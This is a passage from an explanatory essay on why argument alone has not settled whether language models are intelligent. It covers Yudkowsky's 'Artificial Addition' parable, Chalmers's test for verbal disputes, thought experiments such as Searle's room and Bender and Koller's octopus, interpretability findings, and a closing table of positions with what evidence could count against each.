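The objection to the definition is good. Chen and colleagues' reply to critics who say that models lack a world model has the same weakness. They say that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Block's table could contain answers to all such questions without having a model of anything. But as Feser acknowledges, a broad definition doesn't show that their conclusion is false. Miners can tell gold from pyrite by further tests, since gold is nearly four times as dense. For language models, the further tests are studies of the mechanism and controls against known tricks.

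Feser thinks such tests are unnecessary because we already know the answer. He compares AI to stage magic. We know that a conjuror's show isn't real magic, however good it is, because sleight of hand can only produce an imitation. Similarly, he argues, an algorithm responds to the physical properties of symbols, not their meanings, so more data can only make the imitation more convincing.

In comparing intelligence to magic, Feser assumes what he needs to prove. Magic is by definition something that ordinary methods can't produce, so finding an ordinary method shows that a trick isn't magic. Intelligence isn't defined that way, and Feser's own account of it doesn't mention a method. His point about symbols also applies to neurons, which respond to chemicals and voltages, not meanings. He would have to explain why people are intelligent anyway, or hold, as Leibniz did, that human thought is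 more than the work of physical parts.

Gilestro would call this a double standard. He describes a "mimicry trap", in which critics define real intelligence so that no machine can have it, whatever it does, and then treat every success as a better imitation. Feser comes close to this, since he says his view is a conceptual point and not a hypothesis about the evidence, so no result could count against it.

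Gilestro's historical example is the poet Phillis Wheatley, who was enslaved in Boston. Printers there refused to believe that she had written her poems, and eighteen prominent men signed a statement that she had. Gilestro stresses that the moral situations are not comparable and claims only that the reasoning is similar. The example fits imperfectly because Thomas Jefferson denied that the poems were any good, calling them "below the dignity of criticism", whereas today's critics usually admit that a model's answers are good but deny that they show understanding.

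Gilestro describes a study of news sources in which language models agreed with professional ratings on 85 to 97% of unreliable sources, while the human participants did no better than chance. The researchers still warned of an illusion of knowledge, because the models relied on associations between words. Gilestro objects that they treated a success as a defect, which is a fair complaint if their criticism rests only on the kind of mechanism involved. But a model's training data may include people's opinions of a well-known source, and repeating a source's reputation is different from judging its reliability. Experimenters could separate the two by using new sources that nobody had yet written about.

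Gilestro is too quick to dismiss doubts of this kind. Gilestro calls the objection that a model has seen the answers "unfalsifiable by design", yet also describes researchers who investigated it. They ran a system on 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, obtained five solutions that seemed to be new, and then searched the system's written reasoning for signs that it had retrieved the answers. Since researchers can investigate the objection in this way, it is an ordinary scientific doubt.

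The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, gives a better reason than Feser's for treating people and machines differently. A glance is normally enough to recognise a fruit in a grocery shop, but it would not be if you learned that some of the fruit on the shelves might be imitation. Similarly, Maudlin argues that it is reasonable to take other people's behaviour as a sign of intelligence because we know they have human brains. We know that engineers built language models and trained them on human writing, so the same behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence in them.

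This justifies examining machines more closely than people, but not deciding the result in advance. Maudlin also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers and be far smaller than Block's table. That would follow only if we already knew that the models were unintelligent. His own principle that we should take account of all the available information also applies to what researchers have found inside the models.

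## Why has argument alone not settled the question?

Chen and colleagues and the philosopher Feser had much the same evidence about what language models can do, but reached opposite conclusions about whether the models are intelligent. *Artificial Addition* (2007), a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, describes a similar deadlock in which people argue about whether machines can add without knowing what adding involves.

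### A world without arithmetic

The people in the parable are born able to count and add sheep, but don't know how they do it. Their philosophers write down what seems obvious in formulas such as Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen. Their pocket calculators contain a giant lookup table, typed in by experts, that covers numbers up to a hundred. If someone enters two hundred plus two hundred, the calculator displays "Error: Outrange".

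Many philosophers conclude that the machines only simulate addition. Others think a number gets its meaning from its relations to other numbers, so the symbol for thirty-seven needs no internal structure. The leading experts expect to wait at least a century for a machine that adds as well as a twelve-year-old. Others propose quicker routes or explain why the task is hopeless:

- Store enough facts to cover common sense, and real addition will start to appear.
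- Experts could never type in that many facts, so build a machine that learns the relations between numbers as children do, by looking at sets of apples.
- Build a machine that understands ordinary language, so that it can pick up sums from the Web.
- Nobody knows what arithmetic is, these proposals only sound like progress, and the problem is probably too hard for people to solve.
- Develop a general adder by evolution, as nature did.
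- Work from the bottom up and let arithmetic emerge, because complex systems are unpredictable.
- Wait for computers as powerful as a brain, which will arrive on 27 April 2031 between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning.
- Scan every neuron in a human brain and simulate the circuits that add.
- Train neural networks, which are just like the brain and can learn to add without their makers ever knowing how.
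- Gödel's theorem shows that no formal system can capture arithmetic, so the brain must use quantum physics to add.
- If human arithmetic were simple enough to put into a computer, people couldn't count high enough to build computers.
- Translate the rules for adding into Chinese, as in John Searle's "Chinese Calculator Experiment", and you will see that the system contains only labels and no real numbers.

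Readers of the parable know that a machine can add large numbers if it represents each one as a row of digits and has rules for combining the digits, but nobody in the parable looks for such a method. Even the speaker who admits that nobody understands arithmetic assumes that nobody ever will. Yudkowsky thinks that calling something "emergent" or "unknowable" is a way to avoid looking for an insight that people could have.

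His example of such an insight comes from real AI research. When a burglar alarm rings, there was probably a burglar, but if you then hear that there was a small earthquake, there probably wasn't. Standard logic can't represent this, because adding a premise never cancels a conclusion. Researchers invented dozens of special logics to get around the problem, while Judea Pearl's work on networks of probabilities dealt with it directly. Suppose that a house has nine burglaries and one earthquake in 10,000 nights, and that each sets off the alarm. When the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary is 9 in 10. If you then learn that there was an earthquake, the chance falls back to about 9 in 10,000, because the earthquake would have set off the alarm anyway.

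### How the parable has aged

Yudkowsky wrote that "somehow the clever ideas never work", referring to schemes such as learning arithmetic from the Web. *The world where LLMs are possible*, a reply posted on LessWrong in 2023, points out that learning from the Web did work. Developers trained networks on enormous amounts of internet text, and the networks became good at a wide range of tasks. The speakers who recommended neural networks and more computing power were also largely right.

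According to the reply, the comparison between intelligence and arithmetic fails because language and induction, the ability to get a rule from examples, are each more complicated than arithmetic but only a part of intelligence. Learning language is therefore a sensible way to get to intelligence, even though it would be a strange way to get to arithmetic. The reply suggests that Yudkowsky expected intelligence to have a simple core from which language and other abilities would follow. The success of language models is fairly weak evidence against this, since a simple core could exist even if nobody needed it to build a chatbot.

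The strange way of getting a machine to do arithmetic, training it on text, also worked. The reply's remark that language models were still poor at calculation is out of date. Llama 3.1 learned to add small numbers by representing them as positions on circles. Yudkowsky was therefore right that numbers need internal structure for a machine to add them, but nobody had to discover that structure first, because the model developed it during training.

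Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that people can build a system without understanding it. If the people in the parable had trained a network to add, they would have had a useful machine but known no more about addition than before. Evolution had already given each of them a brain that could add, and they still didn't understand how addition works.

This defends the parable's advice to look for the missing insight, but not its prediction that nothing would work without it. Yudkowsky repeated that prediction in 2008, arguing that real progress requires people to understand what they are trying to make, according to the summary by MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. A reader objected that "You can build things you don't understand", as machine learning regularly shows. The reader was right, and Yudkowsky later described the history of AI in similar terms. *Intelligence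 Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, says the field recently progressed by finding ways to "grow" AI systems, after attempts to understand intelligence had stalled, and compares today's AI to alchemy rather than chemistry.

The parable therefore describes the dispute about intelligence well, even though it is a poor forecast. People can now build systems that seem intelligent, but four separate obstacles prevent them from settling by argument whether those systems are intelligent.

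### One behaviour, several mechanisms

Suppose Ann and Ben each have a spreadsheet that shows the same twelve monthly totals for a shop. Ann keeps the tax rate in one cell, and all twelve formulas refer to it. Ben typed the rate into each formula separately. He also uses a single cell for the staff discount and the loyalty discount, because both happen to be 10%. Nobody could tell the spreadsheets apart by reading the totals. But if Ben changes the tax rate in one formula, he updates only that month's total, and if he changes the staff discount, he changes the loyalty discount too.

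*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that training tends to produce networks like Ben's spreadsheet. It calls their representations fractured, because they split up information that belongs together, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that such faults are largely invisible in ordinary results, because two representations can match on everything an observer sees and still differ when somebody alters part of the process they describe. Some networks are better organised than the proposed tendency suggests. Llama, for example, uses the same neurons for sums and for questions about months.

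Two people who look only at a model's ordinary answers could argue indefinitely about whether it is more like Ann's spreadsheet or Ben's. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports that O'Connor reached a similar conclusion, that behaviour alone can't settle whether language models take part in "language games", Wittgenstein's term for the shared activities in which words have their use. Changing the tax rate would help observers tell Ann's spreadsheet from Ben's, but collecting more answers of the same kind would not.

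### One word, several meanings

Some disputes persist because people use the same word differently. In an example from the philosopher William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the tree is always between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. The dispute ends once people separate the two meanings.

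David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. He offers a test:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute is at least partly about facts. If there is none, it is probably verbal.

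If people who disagreed about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer stopped using that word, they would still disagree about whether he had attacked his ex-wife with a knife. But people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about everything else about it. Dropping the word can fail as a test if a language has no other words for the disagreement, though Chalmers thinks this happens in English only with very basic concepts. He also accepts that some verbal disputes matter, since whether an act counts as torture, for instance, can have serious consequences.

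Chalmers recommends replacing the disputed word in questions such as "What is intelligence?" with numbered terms. In the exchange between Chen and colleagues and Feser, "intelligence₁" could mean the broad ability that Chen and colleagues had in mind, and "intelligence₂" could mean the capacity to reason with abstract concepts that Feser had in mind. Someone could consistently say that a model has intelligence₁ but lacks intelligence₂, so part of the dispute is verbal.

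Another part isn't, because Feser denies that an algorithm could have intelligence₂. We can apply Chalmers's test again by banning the word "concept" and asking whether a model uses one internal state for many examples of a thing, and whether that state helps it reach correct conclusions about new examples. Researchers can investigate both questions. If Feser accepted that a model did both and still denied that it had concepts, the test would have narrowed the dispute to whether the model's internal states mean anything.

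In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Don't expect AGI anytime soon* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), a commenter asked a sceptic to avoid the word "intelligence" and name a specific capability. It had to be one that machines would need to take over, that might well exist in 500 years, and that had no chance of existing by 2043. The sceptic agreed that "intelligent" is not well defined but objected that questions of meaning are not trivial. Both had a point, but unless the sceptic named a capability, nobody could check the forecast.

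The word "understanding" also causes trouble because it has more than one meaning. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. Someone who says that models understand and someone who says they don't may both be right if they mean different kinds.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that the dispute about understanding is more than verbal, because people have to decide when to trust a model. They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case and gets an unexpected diagnosis. She could ignore the question of understanding and look up the model's score on a medical test, but a model that scores 95% may still rely on shortcuts. She could check how it did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the disease, which she doesn't yet know. So she needs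 to know whether the diagnosis depends on how the disease works or only on medical phrases that often occur together.

That question can still be asked without the word "understand", so by Chalmers's test it is a question of fact. Queloz and Beckmann add that the doctor has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name. Whether she uses the word matters less than whether she can answer the question. She could, for example, change a symptom that bears on the diagnosis, then an irrelevant detail, and see which change affects the model's answer.

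### Machines that nobody can picture

Thought experiments rely on people's intuitions about an imagined machine, and the Chinese Calculator shows how those intuitions can mislead. It seems to contain only labels, as Searle's room does, but a calculator that follows the rules for adding gives the right total for numbers nobody has typed into it before. We can correct our intuition about the calculator because we know how addition works, but we have no such check for a machine that holds conversations in Chinese.

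Paul and Patricia Churchland made a related point by imagining a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. Light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces them, but the room stays dark. The man might conclude that light must be something else, but he would have to wave the magnet hundreds of trillions of times a second to produce visible light. Imagining somebody sorting Chinese symbols by hand may be equally unhelpful if understanding depends on billions of steps for every word.

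Very large numbers also feel much the same to us even when they differ vastly. For example, two of the tables in Levesque's argument about addition seem equally enormous, but only the smaller could exist.

Intuitions about imagined machines have also led to wrong predictions. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this reasoning to language models in 2020. They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus listens in, learns the patterns in the messages and takes one person's place. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would not know what words such as "coconut" refer to, and that no system trained only on the form of language,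 however large, could learn meaning.

"Climbing towards NLU" used a thought experiment to argue that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning. It also reported that GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained purely on text. But GPT-J and Pythia, which had only such training, later got most sums of small numbers right. Their success doesn't refute the claim about meaning, because a model could add correctly without knowing that "eight" can refer to eight coconuts. But it shows that the thought experiment was a poor guide to what models could learn from text.

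Even a real program can mislead the person who wrote it. In a famous 1970 conversation, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU seemed to understand English remarkably well. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, recalls in *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* that by 1986 Winograd believed he had fooled himself and the whole field.

Chapman also argues that AI concerns machines that could physically exist. He says that if an algorithm would still be far from the answer after a trillion years on 10^100 processors, a proof that it eventually finds the answer is of no interest as AI. By this standard, Block's table of conversations has little relevance to AI.

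### No accepted theory

The man with the magnet could look up how fast to wave it, because physicists have a theory of light that covers speeds nobody can picture. But researchers have no accepted theory of which mechanisms are enough for intelligence. Block admitted that he could say little about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacked. Newell and Simon named a mechanism they thought was enough, but they offered it as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

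When researchers looked for an adder inside Llama, they already knew what addition was, so they could predict how copying activity from one question into another would change the model's answer. The people in the parable, who had no theory of addition, could have studied the same neurons without recognising what they had found.

With medical diagnosis we are closer to the people in the parable, because philosophers disagree about what it takes to understand a disease. Queloz and Beckmann list several accounts. On one account, people understand something if they can tell what would happen if part of it changed. On others, they must be able to cope with new and varied cases, see how the facts fit together, or find a single rule behind many cases. Suppose a model correctly explains how a disease's symptoms, course and treatment are related, but wrongly predicts the effect of a new drug. It seems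 to understand how the facts fit together but not what would happen if something changed. We could know everything about the model's mechanism and still disagree about which account to use.

Some people conclude that intelligence cannot be explained. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* replies that people have often wrongly said this about other things. As late as 1903, Lord Kelvin thought that life needed a vital principle beyond physics and chemistry. The paper also argues that intelligence must have some regular structure, because the same kind of brain that once chipped handaxes went on to invent nuclear reactors, whereas bees build hives but cannot build dams.

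This is a good reason to expect that a theory is possible, but we can't infer from it what the theory would look like. A brain with a large collection of methods, as Minsky proposed, might be just as versatile as one with a single general method. The supplement also accepts that a particular language model may have no description that is both short and complete, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread over many places. We understand fire without being able to predict where every ember will go, and we might likewise understand intelligence in general without being able to explain each answer a model gives.

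### Why AI has no agreed standard of progress

People who disagree about what intelligence is will probably also disagree about whether machines are getting closer to it. Chapman adds that AI borrows its standards from six fields. Scientists want true explanations, engineers want practical solutions, mathematicians want proofs, philosophers want convincing arguments, designers want products that people like, and performers want an amazed audience. The same result can meet some of these standards and fail others.

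OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by switching on two settings. This was progress in engineering because the same model could now do more. It was also useful to scientists because nothing else had changed, so they knew the settings had caused the rise. When a new model scores much higher than the last one, engineers may be just as pleased, but scientists learn much less because many things have changed at once.

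Chapman thinks that AI researchers picked up a bad habit from philosophy of starting with an intuition and then looking for arguments to support it. In the early decades of AI, a program might build a network of labelled points, and its makers would call this "knowledge" without showing that it was. He recommends experiments with enough controls to rule out all but one explanation. Writing around 2018, he also suggested that neural translation might be little more than a lookup table, which is hard to reconcile with what later models can do. The kind of experiments he recommends would have helped to test that suggestion.

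### What argument can do

Argument can show that a definition of intelligence is bad, as Block did by describing an unintelligent machine that met one. It can also show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. *Understanding Large Language Models* criticises people who count a model's failures against it but dismiss its successes as memorisation. Anyone who reasons like this will conclude that the model lacks understanding, however well it does.

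Argument is most useful when it draws different predictions from rival views. If a model has only memorized sums as strings of text, it should do worse on rare sums than on common ones. If it has a general method, it should do about equally well on both, and researchers should be able to change its answer by altering the number it has stored. An experiment can then show which prediction is right.

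Queloz and Beckmann divide the debate about language models into three camps. "Anthropomorphisers" readily say that models understand, while "deflationists" prefer statistical or mathematical descriptions. "Indifferentists" think it doesn't matter whether models understand, as long as the outputs are good. The table lists these three camps alongside positions on intelligence in general. If a position is partly about what a word should mean, observations can test only its other claims.

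| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it | Could any observation count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is a capacity for sensible behaviour | Nothing beyond the behaviour itself | A conceivable machine that behaves sensibly without intelligence | No, because it is a definition |
| Intelligence also depends on the mechanism | Nothing about behaviour in general, but a machine with a limited table will fail outside it | A good argument that a complete table would be intelligent | Not against the definition, but observations can show which mechanism a machine has |
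| Running a program is never enough for understanding | No particular failure | A convincing account of how a program's symbols could have meaning | No, if its defenders treat it as a conceptual truth |
| Training on text alone can't give words meaning | Failures where a task depends on what words refer to | Reliable success on such tasks after training on text alone | Partly, because success may not settle what the words mean to the model |
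| Models understand much as people do | A model that can explain something can usually also use it | Gaps between explaining and using that are much larger than in people | Yes |
| Statistical descriptions are enough to explain models | Failures wherever familiar patterns in text mislead | General mechanisms that control answers to unfamiliar questions | Yes, unless its defenders count every mechanism as mere statistics |
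| Only a model's outputs matter | Models with equally good records are equally reliable on new cases | Equally good records followed by very different results on new cases | Yes, for the prediction |
| A model contains many mechanisms of uneven quality | Disabling one mechanism may leave an ability intact, and strengthening a good one may correct errors | A single mechanism behind all of a model's successes at a task | Yes |
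| Intelligence has one general mechanism | Damaging it impairs every kind of task | Versatile systems in which damage impairs only particular tasks | Yes, if experimenters allow for shared parts such as memory |
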